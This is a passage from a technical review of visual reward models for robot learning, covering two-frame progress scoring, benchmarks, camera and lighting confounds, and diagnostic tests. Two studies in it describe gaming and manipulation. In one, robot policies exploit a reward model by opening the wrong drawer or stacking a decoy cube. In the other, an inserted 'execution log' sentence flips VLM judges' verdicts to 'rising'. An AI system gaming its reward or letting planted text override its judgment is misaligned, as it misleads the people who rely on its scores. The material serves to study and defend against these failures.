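Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, came closer to a controlled comparison. They trained three models from the same VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, on recordings from 24 sources, of which 20 are real-robot datasets, two contain human video and two come from simulation. They took 11 evenly spaced frames from each recording and used their time order as the label.

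| Model | Images | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Current and earlier | Which of the two is closer to the goal |
| Progress | Current | Progress from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 |
| Completion | Current | Task finished or not |

Each model could also receive the episode's first frame. Training mixed examples with and without it.

The models differed in how they were trained as well as in whether they used one frame or two. The contrastive model learned to prefer one written answer over another, while the progress model learned to reproduce a reasoned answer with a number. Wu and colleagues also updated the image encoder for the progress model but kept it frozen for the other two models. Any gap between the models could come from these training differences.

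Both models are only modestly accurate. Training raised the contrastive model's rank correlation with the true order from 0.257 to 0.296, which means it went from roughly 63% to 65% correct if both answers were about equally common. The progress model's average error fell from 0.378 to 0.302. But if the test frames were spread evenly over the 11 levels, as the training frames were, a model that always answered 0.5 would have an average error of only 0.273. The trained model can still be useful, because a robot can't use a constant answer to determine which state is better.

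In the reinforcement learning experiments, policies trained with rewards from any of the three models outperformed a policy that had only imitated demonstrations, and the progress reward worked best. The pairwise reward was at a disadvantage because it gives +1 for any forward step and −1 for any backward step, however large. Its lower success rate is therefore weak evidence about the value of a second frame.

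Because the first frame is optional, an engineer can make a cleaner comparison by running the same trained progress model with and without it, keeping the weights, training data and output format unchanged. Wu and colleagues don't report separate accuracy figures for inputs with and without the first frame, and their test doesn't vary the room while holding progress fixed.

### RRM-Bench-1K and real failures

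RoboPulse leaves out the hesitations and accidents that a reward model meets in use. In its successor, RoboPulse++, models judge whether progress is rising or falling in each of 2,244 intervals from recordings of robots at work. *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which introduced RoboPulse++, favours models that read a sequence of frames over models that compare two. It argues that in a repetitive task, the same movement can be progress or regression depending on what came before.

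Liang and colleagues tested both kinds of input in RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark that accompanies their survey and contains 1,117 videos of robots carrying out 52 tasks on a public testing platform. Five types of robot ran learned policies, so the failures are real rather than reversed or edited footage. Up to three cameras filmed each attempt. Some videos appear again with an instruction that covers only part of the task.

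Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed, attempted without success, or undone. A set of rules turned these marks into a progress curve that falls when the robot loses something it had achieved. In one recording, a robot returning books to a shelf knocks the shelf over, and the curve drops to zero. The videos also include four kinds of difficult case:

- The robot moves as if doing the task but has no effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper.
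- The robot handles an object successfully but chooses the wrong object, place or order.
- The robot achieves something and then undoes it.
- The camera doesn't show what is needed to judge the task.

Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators. Nineteen are specialized reward models, seven are general VLMs, and one, Jev 1.14, assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers. TimeRewarder is not among them. In the main test, evaluators must determine whether progress rose or fell between two images one second apart. The test covers 17,381 such transitions and leaves out those in which progress stayed the same.

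### Why accuracy is misleading

Progress rose in 90.2% of the transitions, so a program that always answered "rising" would be right more often than any of the 27 evaluators. The most accurate evaluator, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 86.5%.

Falls are a better test, and two numbers describe how well a model detects them. *Recall* is the share of real falls that the model reports, and *precision* is the share of reported falls that are real. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, and *Macro-F1* averages the F1 for falls with the F1 for rises. The program that always answers "rising" finds no falls, so its Macro-F1 is 0.474. It still beats 9 of the 18 specialized models that can work from a single camera.

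A common way to evaluate progress models has a similar flaw. It correlates the model's estimate with elapsed time in successful recordings, so a model that tracked only time would get a perfect score. RoboReward, a model that grades attempts from 1 to 5, scored 0.807 on this measure, but its F1 for detecting when progress fell was only 0.072. In 131 attempts, progress fell at some point or ended short of completion. On most of these, 17 of the 27 evaluators followed elapsed time more closely than actual progress.

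Of the 1,702 falls, half ended a failed attempt and 41% followed a dropped object or a failed release. Only 66 involved losing something already achieved, and these came from seven attempts, so results for that group are uncertain.

Robo-Dopamine and VLAC did much worse here than on RoboPulse. Robo-Dopamine's 3-billion-parameter model identified 41% of rises and 40% of falls, and the smaller VLAC model identified 37% and 31%. Part of the drop comes from counting "unchanged" as a wrong answer. The test also used the same camera image for all three of Robo-Dopamine's camera slots and left its goal image blank. With real images from the other cameras, it identified 59% of rises and 48% of falls. Even so, a high score on carefully selected pairs is a poor predictor of how well a comparator handles each second of a real attempt.

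### Two frames or the whole video

Liang and colleagues asked the general VLMs two kinds of question. A pair query showed two images one second apart, labelled as before and after, and asked which was closer to completing the task. A sequence query showed one image per second from the whole video and asked for a completion score from 0 to 100 for each image. The benchmark then subtracted consecutive scores to find the direction of each change.

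| Model | Recall of falls, pairs | Recall of falls, sequence | Precision of falls, pairs | Precision of falls, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.355 | 0.244 | 0.326 | 0.736 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.466 | 0.176 | 0.123 | 0.442 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.212 | 0.129 | 0.200 | 0.679 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.331 | 0.237 | 0.264 | 0.697 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.236 | 0.112 | 0.183 | 0.529 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.464 | 0.075 | 0.145 | 0.322 |
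| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.384 | 0.196 | 0.287 | 0.688 |

All seven models found more falls with pairs than with sequences, but also raised more false alarms. GPT-6.1 Sol's figures correspond to about 600 real falls and 1,250 false alarms with pairs, compared with about 415 and 150 with sequences. A robot trained on the pair judgments would often lose reward for a correct movement, while one trained on the sequence judgments would more often keep reward after a mistake.

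One explanation is that two images expose local changes, while the model smooths them out over a longer sequence. But the pair prompt also required an answer of +1 or −1, with no option for "unchanged", whereas in a sequence a model could repeat the previous score. The seven VLMs did so on 16% to 61% of transitions. Since the test contains only real changes, every repeated score counts as a miss. Forcing a choice therefore tends to raise recall and produce more false alarms, regardless of the number of images.

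Results from Jev 1.14 suggest that the answer format matters. In sequence queries, the model computes progress as a weighted average of five levels, so its score almost always changes slightly. It repeated a score on only 4.3% of transitions. Switching from pairs to sequences improved both its recall and its precision. This is only one model, but it showed no trade-off between the two when "unchanged" was rare in both formats. A pair query with an "unchanged" option would help separate the two explanations.

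General VLMs were fairly sensitive to falls caused by drops and failed releases, but much less sensitive to the 54 falls caused by the robot putting an object in the wrong place. They found 4% to 35% of these 54 with pairs and at most 6% with sequences. A wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction, and comparing with an earlier frame can't replace that check.

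### When the camera misses the task

In 22 videos, the camera shows nothing that would help judge the task. With pair queries, six of the seven VLMs reported progress on 55% to 99% of the transitions. These rates may overstate false credit because the prompt forced the VLMs to choose a direction. Random guessing would give 50%, and because robots usually move forward, a model could reasonably answer +1 every time. In sequence queries, which allowed repeated scores, the same VLMs reported a rise on at most 7.2% of these transitions.

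More worryingly, three specialized models, Flora-Rewarder, VLAC-Cut and SOLE-R1, scored 60% to 66% of the transitions as progress, although no prompt required them to choose a direction. Some of these score increases may be tiny, since a model with finely graded scores rarely repeats a score exactly.

Liang and colleagues also compared clear and obstructed views of the same attempt. The obstructed view lowered Macro-F1 for 24 of 26 evaluators. This drop doesn't necessarily indicate a confound, because a camera that can't see the drawer provides less information about it.

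Changing the order of the cameras is closer to a test of irrelevant appearance. Seven specialized models accept several camera images and treat one as the primary view. On 18 clips, Liang and colleagues changed which camera was primary and compared the answers with those from an identical rerun. For every model, the share of matching answers was 0.10 to 0.49 lower after the swap than after the rerun. The robot's behaviour was the same, so much of this disagreement comes from how the model receives the scene. But some models expect a room camera in one input position and a wrist camera in another, and the wrist camera moves during the attempt. The experiment therefore shows that the models are sensitive to camera order, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a static confound.

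### Comparing different recordings

The benchmark doesn't systematically vary wall colour, lighting or object colour, and its main test would mostly miss their effects anyway. The test measures changes within one video by subtracting successive scores, even for models that score single images, which cancels whatever the room adds to both scores. The general VLMs received either two images or many, so they provide no comparison with single-image scoring either.

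Comparing final scores across attempts is more relevant. Liang and colleagues ranked the attempts by final score, apparently with all tasks in one list, and counted how many in the top tenth were complete successes.

| Evaluator | How it reads the video | Complete successes in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | Eight frames together | 100% |
| RoboReward | The video up to each point | 93% |
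| RynnValue, larger version | Eight frames together | 90% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Sequence of images, one per second | 87% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 | Pairs of frames, with three estimates averaged | 50% |
| Random choice | None | 47% |
| ProcVLM | Windows of eight observations | 45% |
| VLAC, larger version | Adjacent pairs, with the changes added up | 40% |

Cancelling the room should help most in this kind of ranking, yet the models built on pairs did no better than chance or only slightly better. VLAC adds up judgments over 64 frames, so accumulated error is a plausible reason for its result. Robo-Dopamine again had one camera view in three slots. The testing platform also uses standardized setups, so there may have been few differences between rooms to cancel. These results show that a model can compare two frames and still judge whole attempts poorly, but they don't show that cancellation fails.

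Failed attempts show a similar spread. Liang and colleagues counted how many of 34 failures from the first two kinds of difficult case had a final score that reached the median for successful attempts at the same task. The share was 3% with Flora-Rewarder, 6% with GPT-6.1 Sol, 56% with the smallest Robo-Dopamine model and 72% with the larger VLAC model. It was also 56% with Wu and colleagues' progress model, which the benchmark ran on single frames, so failures often received high scores with both one-frame and two-frame input.

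### Rival explanations for better scores

More training data could explain much of the difference between models. VLAC-Cut, a relative of VLAC trained on recordings with failures and recoveries, had an F1 for falls of 0.272, against 0.169 for the larger VLAC model. But VLAC-Cut is also several times larger than that model and reads the whole video in one pass, so the training data may not account for the whole gain.

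Performance also depends on the underlying VLM. With the same pair prompt, Macro-F1 ranged from 0.474 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.632 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Size seems to matter less within a family of specialized models, where using the larger version changed Macro-F1 by −0.007 to +0.027. How the frames are presented can matter as much as the choice of model. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.528 with GVL's shuffled frames, 0.564 with an ordered sequence and 0.621 with pairs. Each method uses more than one image, so these scores don't measure the value of adding a second.

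Extra images can also help without cancelling anything. When GPT-6.1 Sol was given three camera views of each moment instead of one, its Macro-F1 on pair queries rose from 0.635 to 0.727. It also did better than a majority vote over its three single-view answers, which suggests that it combined information from the views. An earlier frame might help in the same way, by showing the handle before the gripper covers it. The dummy reference in the decisive experiment can't rule this out, because it only repeats the current image. To do so, the engineer would also have to check whether the comparator keeps its advantage on frames where the whole drawer is visible.

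Some current models can order two frames from the same episode well above chance, at least on carefully selected pairs. LOReL's results also make it credible that training on reversed pairs helps a robot. The algebra makes it plausible that a second frame reduces a learned reward's sensitivity to the room, but these experiments don't establish it. An engineer could run a relatively simple first test with Wu and colleagues' progress model by filming the same drawer positions in many differently lit and coloured kitchens, running the model with and without the first frame, and checking which version ranks the drawer positions correctly across rooms.

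## What a two-frame score still gets wrong

Comparing two frames can cancel only what they share, and the remaining differences aren't necessarily progress on the task. A two-frame score can be trusted only if five conditions hold, and the table shows how each can fail in the kitchen.

| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The scene stays the same between the frames | Someone knocks the camera, and the whole cabinet seems to move |
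| The robot's own body doesn't dominate the change | The arm swings across the picture while the drawer stays shut |
| The object that changes is the one in the instruction | The robot opens the drawer above |
| Equal progress changes the score equally everywhere | A white drawer in a white cabinet barely changes the score as it opens |
| The first frame is clear and shows the usual starting state | The drawer is already open when the episode begins |

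### The scene changes between the frames

An image encoder often divides a picture into a grid and describes each cell with a list of features. Subtracting these features cell by cell assumes that each cell shows the same part of the scene in both frames. If someone knocks the camera and the view shifts by one cell, the subtraction may compare a drawer handle with the bare wood next to it. Passing clouds and automatic exposure leave the cells aligned but can change the features in all of them.

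Research on *change captioning*, in which a model describes in a sentence what changed between two pictures, shows how much harm a moving camera does. *Robust Change Captioning* (Park, Darrell and Rohrbach, 2019) started with almost 40,000 computer-generated pictures of simple objects and made two later versions of each, one in which only the camera position or the lighting differed and one in which an object had also changed colour or texture, appeared, disappeared or moved.

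The table compares four of their models using CIDEr, a measure of how closely a generated sentence matches reference descriptions. Higher is better.

| What the model compares | All real changes | Moved objects only | No real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 36.2 | 18.0 | 98.2 |
| Encoder features, cell by cell | 51.8 | 26.5 | 105.3 |
| Features pooled from a region the model selects | 87.2 | 49.6 | 106.6 |
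| Full model, with a separate region for each picture | 94.6 | 56.4 | 110.8 |

The model that used pixel subtraction did worst, although it also received the encoder features of both pictures. The largest improvement came from selecting a region before subtracting, so the weakness comes more from subtracting parts of the pictures that don't correspond than from subtraction itself.

All four models did well when nothing had really changed. Their main weakness was missing real changes, especially movement. The full model identified only 45% of moved objects as moved, and it mistook most of the others for a camera shift. Half of its training pairs contained no real change, which probably biased it toward answering "no change". A reward model trained on many pairs with a shaken camera could develop the same bias. It would give fewer false rewards, but it would also miss drawers that really had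 moved.

Later methods search the other picture for matching content instead of comparing fixed positions. *Finding It at Another Side* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proposed an early encoder of this kind, because a change of viewpoint can overwhelm the change a model should describe. *Distractors-Immune Representation Learning with Cross-modal Contrastive Regularization for Change Captioning* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2024) also trained the features of the two pictures to agree under different viewpoints. In its tests on pairs sorted by how far the camera had moved, direct subtraction did worst.

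Matching doesn't solve the problem, though. On a dataset with drastic camera shifts, Tu and colleagues' full method reached a CIDEr of 84.1, compared with 79.6 for a plain matching model. The full method reached 123.6 on the dataset of Park and colleagues, but the datasets may differ in other ways, so the size of the gap between them is only suggestive. Matching also carries a particular risk for drawers, because a matcher that ignored position would pair the drawer front with itself wherever it went and subtract away the movement. Tu and colleagues do give their model position information, but it still described moved objects worse than any other type of change.

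These scenes are synthetic and the models produce sentences instead of rewards, but the results suggest correcting for camera motion before comparing the frames. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026) does this for videos from head-mounted cameras by tracking points and subtracting the average movement of the background. This works best when the camera's movement shifts everything by about the same amount. If a sideways knock moves the wall by 4 pixels and the nearer drawer by 6, the correction leaves 2 pixels of movement in a drawer that nobody touched.

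A learned comparator may also learn to encode irrelevant changes. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) studied a related network that compresses the change between two frames into a code, which a second network uses to predict the later frame. The method relies on the robot's actions explaining most of what changes. This assumption failed in simulated walking and running tasks with videos playing in the background, a shaking camera and changing body colours, and the codes captured much of the irrelevant change. In similar tests, *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) found that performance fell by a factor of 2.7 with moving backgrounds and 4.4 when the camera and colours changed too.

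Nikulin and colleagues improved the codes by redesigning the network, but the resulting policies were only slightly better than ones trained directly on the few available action labels. Performance became about four times better when they also used those labels, which covered at most 2.5% of the data, to train the codes. For a drawer, the equivalent would be to measure its real position in a small share of the training pairs, which requires a sensor and some recording time, so that the network can learn which change matters.

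A general-purpose VLM can report disturbances separately from object changes. *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (2026) includes a prompt that covers object changes as well as occlusion, blur, and shifts in lighting or viewpoint. The prompt omits the robot's command so that the model can't infer from it that the action succeeded. An engineer could use such a report to discard unreliable comparisons, but this would require an extra model call and lose some feedback.

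Where possible, it is easier to prevent disturbances than to correct for them. A rigid mount keeps the camera from moving, and fixed exposure prevents automatic brightness changes, both of which are common. If the camera has moved permanently, the engineer can take a new reference frame, but has to add the progress made before the move, because the new comparison starts from zero.

### The arm changes more than the drawer

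*Segment to Focus* (2026) separates changes in the part of the scene relevant to control from changes in distractors such as a moving background. Removing background movement isn't enough for a reward model, because the robot's arm and shadow also move when it acts, without necessarily advancing the task.

Verghese and Atkeson observed this with VIP, a reward model that measures how close the current image is to a goal image. In one run, a real robot had to fold a cloth by carrying one corner to the opposite one. The goal image showed the gripper above the two stacked corners. The robot learned to skip the first corner, move straight to the opposite one and stop there. Subtracting the first frame's score would not have helped, because the arm had moved towards its position in the goal image.

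One remedy is to mask the robot before comparing the frames. *ALAN* (Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak, 2023) did this for a real arm exploring two play kitchens, using a segmentation model trained on 200 images to find and remove the robot's pixels. The system then compared the remaining pixels, as well as features from a pretrained network, to map where something had changed. It blurred the images to suppress shadows and reflections. Comparing with the episode's first frame led to better exploration than comparing with the previous frame, probably because changes between neighbouring frames were too small to detect reliably.

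The robot received reward for any change it made to objects. Mendonca and colleagues then tested whether it could use its recordings to reach a goal image, giving it ten attempts per task.

| Exploration method | Cabinet | Knife | Fridge | Top shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the whole image | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Masked change | 70% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Masked change plus uncertainty about that change | 100% | 60% | 70% | 80% |

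The whole-image method spent much of its time on actions that helped it predict the arm better, because the arm filled so much of the picture. The masked methods did better, but they also had a different objective. We can't tell how much of the gain came from the mask, because the experiment didn't include a version that rewarded unmasked change.

A mask also has to cover the same pixels in both frames, or its own outline will look like a change. Suppose the arm covers 25% of the first picture and 30% of the later one, and 10% of the picture is covered in both. The mask then removes 45% of the picture from the comparison. If the masked part contains the handle, the drawer may seem not to have moved until the arm withdraws. Blurring can also hide a small movement along with the shadow.

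Masking the arm removes the evidence of success when the goal is the gripper's position. In LOReL's task of reaching a marker, success and failure could look identical after masking. The same applies to part of a grasping task, since a spoon held in closed fingers may look no different from one lying on the worktop once the fingers are masked. The robot's joint sensors can measure the gripper's position and opening without a camera, so an engineer can mask the arm for the visual comparison and use the sensors for the part of the task that involves the gripper.

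Verghese and Atkeson instead track points on the relevant objects. Their model learns from human videos how those points should move at each stage of a task, and the robot earns reward when they move in the predicted direction. In one failed attempt, the robot missed the microwave handle but pulled back as if holding it. VIP gave some reward for this, while the tracking method gave none because the microwave hadn't moved.

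The difference showed up in training too. Training with either reward started from the same imitation policy, and the robot had 100 practice episodes in each of three runs.

| Task | Before practice | VIP | Object motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 45.0% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Fold cloth | 45.0% | 8.3% | 73.3% |
| Wipe counter | 40.0% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

VIP made the robot worse on all three tasks. But VIP is a general model, while the motion model was trained on videos of each specific task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of following objects. The motion model also depends on a detector, a segmentation model and a point tracker, any of which can lose an object when the arm hides it. It scores only the direction of movement, so if tracking jitter moves the points on a motionless object at random, the formula still gives about a third of the full reward on average. An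 implementation therefore has to ignore very small movements.

### The robot moves the wrong object

Even a perfect mask would keep the change caused by opening the drawer above the one named in the instruction. That change is real and may have the right direction and size, so identifying the mistake requires the instruction.

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) measured what happens when a reward model misses this. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An episode counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot opened the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further and didn't complete the task. The reward came from Robometer, which estimates the probability of success from eight frames.

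They proposed a fix called the *re-rendered reward*. After an episode, the simulator restores the scene at each of the eight moments and moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to where it was at the start. The robot and the middle drawer stay where they were at that moment. The simulator then renders new images, and Robometer scores them with the same instruction. The new images don't show the upper drawer's movement, so it can't earn credit.

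The table gives the average scores for 512 episodes recorded before training. The averages for other failures follow from the published figures.

| Outcome | Episodes | Original score | Above or below average | Re-rendered score | Above or below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 88 | .64 | +.32 | .61 | +.34 |
| Wrong-object failure | 72 | .61 | +.29 | .19 | −.08 |
| Other failure | 352 | .18 | −.14 | .20 | −.07 |
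| All episodes | 512 | .32 | | .27 | |

The columns showing the distance from the average matter because that distance affects which outcomes training makes more common. Suppose training maximizes reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the original policy. The best solution multiplies each episode's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the episode's reward. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average of the episodes it can replace. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other episode, so these failures can become more common without outscoring successes, as long as they outscore the many episodes in which the robot achieves almost nothing.

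Luo and colleagues then trained policies with different rewards and ran some of the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials per reward. The table shows how often each outcome occurred.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong object, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong object, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
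| True task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Re-rendered Robometer | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Judged by success rate alone, the original Robometer reward would have seemed to work. In simulation, the re-rendered version succeeded slightly more often and had far fewer wrong-object failures. On the real arm, it reduced wrong-object failures by 13.3 percentage points compared with the original reward, with a margin of about 10 points either way, so the benefit there is credible but its size is uncertain.

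Two controls support the explanation. Rendering the images again without putting the objects back still increased wrong-object failures, so the new images alone didn't produce the improvement. The second control set the reward to zero whenever an unnamed object moved more than a millimetre. Training with this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 in 512 episodes, because 85 of the 88 original successes had also nudged another drawer.

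The main limitation is that re-rendering needs a simulator that stores the position of every object. With only a camera in a real kitchen, the system can't put the upper drawer back and take the picture again. The policies in the real-arm trials were trained only in simulation. Re-rendering also needs a list of the objects that the instruction names, which is easy to write for "open the middle drawer" but not for "tidy the kitchen". If the robot has to push a mug aside to reach the handle, re-rendering the mug in its original position could create an impossible image in which it overlaps the arm.

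Changing the instruction is not a substitute. Luo and colleagues scored recordings under the correct instruction and again under one that named the upper drawer, then subtracted the second score from the first. The difference usually ranked wrong-object failures above successes. Robometer could detect that the task involved opening a drawer but didn't reliably match "middle" or "top" to the right drawer. Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on recordings of the same action performed on another object in the scene. LOReL's mismatched instructions provide such examples when one recording shows the left drawer being opened and another shows the right.

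Before training, an engineer can also test whether the reward is likely to cause this problem. They record episodes of the original policy, label the wrong-object failures and check whether those failures earn a higher average reward than the episodes they could replace. The test's predictions were correct in all nine of Luo and colleagues' main simulation studies, although two of the studies had already been run when the predictions were made. The test took 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a real robot, a person would have to label the videos.

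### The scene changes how strongly the score responds

Low contrast, an object colour the encoder handles badly, or an arm in front of the handle can weaken the score's response, as the dim light did in the earlier example, and subtraction doesn't correct this.

A second task in *CRITICHACK* shows the harm an unequal response can do. The robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a slightly different red cube nearby as a decoy. Before training, successful stacks scored .55 on average when the correct cube started in one position and .73 when it started in the other. In the first arrangement, stacking the decoy scored higher, at .67. Both outcomes began from the same kind of scene, so subtracting a first-frame score would still have left the decoy ahead.

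After training with Robometer, wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% in this arrangement but fell from 18% to zero when the cubes swapped places. Re-rendering also eliminated these errors in the first arrangement, where it cut the decoy's average score to .01. This removed the incentive to choose the decoy, but successful stacks there still averaged .55, so the score was still not comparable between positions.

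An engineer can correct a uniform change in response by measuring its full range in each room. This requires a goal image taken with the same camera and lighting. If y₀, yₜ and y_g are the scores of the first, current and goal images, the corrected progress is

(yₜ − y₀) / (y_g − y₀)

Suppose the room adds c to every score and multiplies the task's contribution by k. Subtracting the first frame's score removes c, and dividing by the full change from the first frame to the finished task then removes k. In the earlier example of the oak kitchen in dim light, the first frame scores 0.06, the half-open drawer scores 0.26, and a fully open drawer would score 0.46. The ratio is 0.20 / 0.40, or one half, which is correct for a half-open drawer.

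The method needs a goal image for every room, which someone can get by opening the drawer by hand before the episode. Division also magnifies noise. If the difference in the numerator has a standard deviation of 0.14, the error is about 18% of the drawer's full travel in good light and 35% in dim light, even if the denominator is exact. When the encoder's output hardly changes as the drawer moves, the denominator approaches zero and the score becomes useless. The engineer then has to improve the image, for example with a lamp or coloured tape on the handle.

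The correction also assumes that the response is the same in all three images, which isn't true if the arm covers the handle only in the current one. Tu and colleagues point out that such overlap makes an object's features less distinctive, even when a model has matched the pictures correctly. *Robo-Dopamine* uses several cameras, including one near the wrist, so one view can show what another misses. The extra views require more equipment and processing, and they help only if one of them shows the relevant part of the drawer.

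### The starting state disappears

A two-frame score gives the same zero to a drawer that was open all along and one that stayed shut. What that zero means depends on the instruction. The drawer that was already open is a success if the instruction means "make sure the drawer is open", but neither case is a success if it means "open the drawer further".

Losing the starting level can affect even a system with more than one reference, such as *Robo-Dopamine*. It defines progress in the first frame as zero and estimates later progress in three ways: by adding up changes between successive frames, by comparing the current frame with the first, and by comparing it with a goal image. Suppose the drawer is already open and stays open. With a perfect comparator, the first two methods start at 0, while the comparison with the goal gives 1. The system averages the three, so the finished task initially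 receives only 0.33.

An optional check is meant to limit false rewards in unfamiliar situations by giving new estimates less weight when the comparisons with the first frame and the goal disagree. In this example, it would make the system slow to recognise that the task is done. It would be better to compare the *first* frame with the goal before the robot moves, and skip the episode or record it as complete if they match.

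A bad first frame causes a different error. Suppose a person stands in front of the white cabinets while the system takes the reference image, which lowers the first score from 0.54 to 0.24. Every later difference is then 0.30 too high, so a shut drawer reaches the success threshold of 0.3 used earlier. If the system takes five frames before the robot moves and the person appears in only one, using the median score removes the error, while the mean would still be wrong by 0.06. If the person appears in all five, neither helps, and the system should wait for a clear view.

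An engineer can recover the starting level by keeping a separate success check that uses only the current image. Combining this check with the two-frame score is most useful at the end of an episode.

| Change since the first frame | Current image passes success check | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Yes | The robot completed the task, or both scores share an error |
| Large | No | Partial progress, a disturbance, or a change to the wrong object |
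| Near zero | Yes | The task was already complete, or the room misled the success check |
| Near zero | No | No progress, or a change that the encoder missed |

Verghese and Atkeson similarly suggest using one model to give feedback at every step and another to judge success at the end. The success check is again vulnerable to static confounds, so its threshold needs testing in different rooms. A switch or distance sensor on the drawer is more reliable where someone can install one.

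A separate success check may also miss a wrong-object error. In one set of drawer episodes, Luo and colleagues found that Robometer's success estimate exceeded 0.6 in 73% of successes and 89% of wrong-object failures. Robometer's published training method ends an episode when the estimate exceeds 0.6, so the episode would often end with a reward after the robot opened the wrong drawer.

Whether a check on the current image is worth adding depends on the instruction. "Leave the drawer open" describes a final state, so success should be judged from the current image, while the two-frame score provides feedback along the way. A single image can't show whether the robot has followed "Open the drawer ten centimetres further", because that instruction describes a change.

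## Testing whether a reward model still scores the scene

Before training a robot on the reward, an engineer can check for many of these faults by changing one thing about a pair of frames and seeing how the score changes. The tests need recordings of successes and failures in which the drawer's real position is known. Tests 1 and 2 come first because they need no image editing.

| Test | What the score should do | What a failure reveals |
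|---|---|---|
| 1. Give the model the same frame twice | Be zero or "unchanged" | The model gives credit where nothing has happened |
| 2. Reverse the pair | Change sign | The answer doesn't depend on the direction of the change |
| 3. Replace the background, lighting or object colour identically in both frames | Stay put | A static confound still affects the score |
| 4. Make the replacement in one frame only | Stay put | A time-varying confound earns false credit or hides progress |
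| 5. Replace the earlier frame with one from another episode | Move | The model ignores the earlier frame |
| 6. Repeat tests 3 and 4 on a single-image scorer with the same encoder | Move more than the two-frame score in test 3 | The comparison isn't what keeps the score stable |

A score difference passes tests 1 and 2 automatically if its scorer is deterministic. A learned comparator or a general VLM can fail both.

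### Identical frames and reversed pairs

The same-frame test only works if the model is allowed to answer "unchanged". Wu and colleagues' pairwise model can answer 0 for "unchanged" as well as +1 or −1, but the pair prompt in RRM-Bench-1K forced a choice. A pass doesn't prove much, because a model can learn to answer 0 whenever two images match pixel for pixel. Two photographs of a motionless drawer, taken a second apart, are a harder test because their sensor noise differs.

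Reversing the pair catches models that get the right answer without using the movement. Zhao and Yang (2026) used reversal as a filter for this reason in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*. They drew 240 intervals from RoboPulse++, half with rising and half with falling progress, and showed three VLMs up to 12 frames from each. Of the 120 rising intervals, 97 came from the very start of an episode, compared with 3 of the 120 falling ones. Clip length was also associated with the label, so a judge could often give the right answer without tracking the task.

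Zhao and Yang therefore called a falling interval *reversal-consistent* only if the judge answered "falling" for the frames in their true order and "rising" for them in reverse order. They then added one sentence to the prompt, presented as a line from the robot's execution log, and counted how many of these verdicts changed to "rising".

| Judge | Correct in true order | Correct in both orders | Turned by a log claiming progress | Turned by a neutral log | Turned by asking again |
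|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89% | 95 of 120 | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 78% | 74 of 120 | 17 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85% | 91 of 120 | 32 | 0 | 5 |

Between 11% and 21% of the correct verdicts failed the reversal check. Those that passed are more trustworthy but not certain, since a judge guessing at random would pass a quarter of the time. Like reversed pairs in training, the check misses a shadow that always moves with the drawer and doesn't suit instructions such as "move the stapler".

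The log results concern text, but they show how easily something other than the robot's behaviour can change a verdict. The frames were identical in every condition, yet the claim of progress changed verdicts 10 to 35 percentage points more often than the neutral sentence did. A warning that the log might be wrong cut GPT-6.1 Sol's errors from 32 to 1, but on Gemini it also removed the benefit of accurate logs. If the model is supposed to judge the images, leaving the log out is simpler.

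Zhao and Yang's controls are also useful for image edits. Asking the same question again changed about 6% of the verdicts, even though two of the judges ran at the setting meant to minimize randomness. If editing the background also changed 6% of the verdicts, the engineer couldn't attribute those changes to the background. Each edit therefore needs a rerun of the original pair and a *neutral edit*, which puts the images through the same editing process without changing the scene.

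### Changing both frames or only one

Tests 3 and 4 need different pairs of frames, as a little notation makes clear. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution*, describe an image as g(s, x), where s is the state of the task and x is a visual factor, such as the background, that changes according to its own rules. Let D be the two-frame score, s′ a later state of the task and z a different background. An ideal score then satisfies

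D(g(s, x), g(s′, x)) = D(g(s, z), g(s′, z))

D(g(s, x), g(s, z)) = 0

The test that makes the same edit to both frames should use pairs in which the drawer moves. If the drawer stays still, the score difference is zero in every room, so the test would not detect dim light halving the model's response to real progress.

One test edits the scene in one frame while a drawer stays still, so any positive score is false credit. It helps to edit the earlier and later frames in turn, because switching a lamp on may raise the score while switching it off lowers it. Frame pairs with real progress can also show whether an edit hides that progress.

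Wang and colleagues assume that the visual factor is independent of the task's state and the robot's actions. This holds for a poster on the wall but not for the arm's shadow, which moves with the arm. A reward model's scores can therefore stay the same whichever poster is on the wall and still depend on the shadow.

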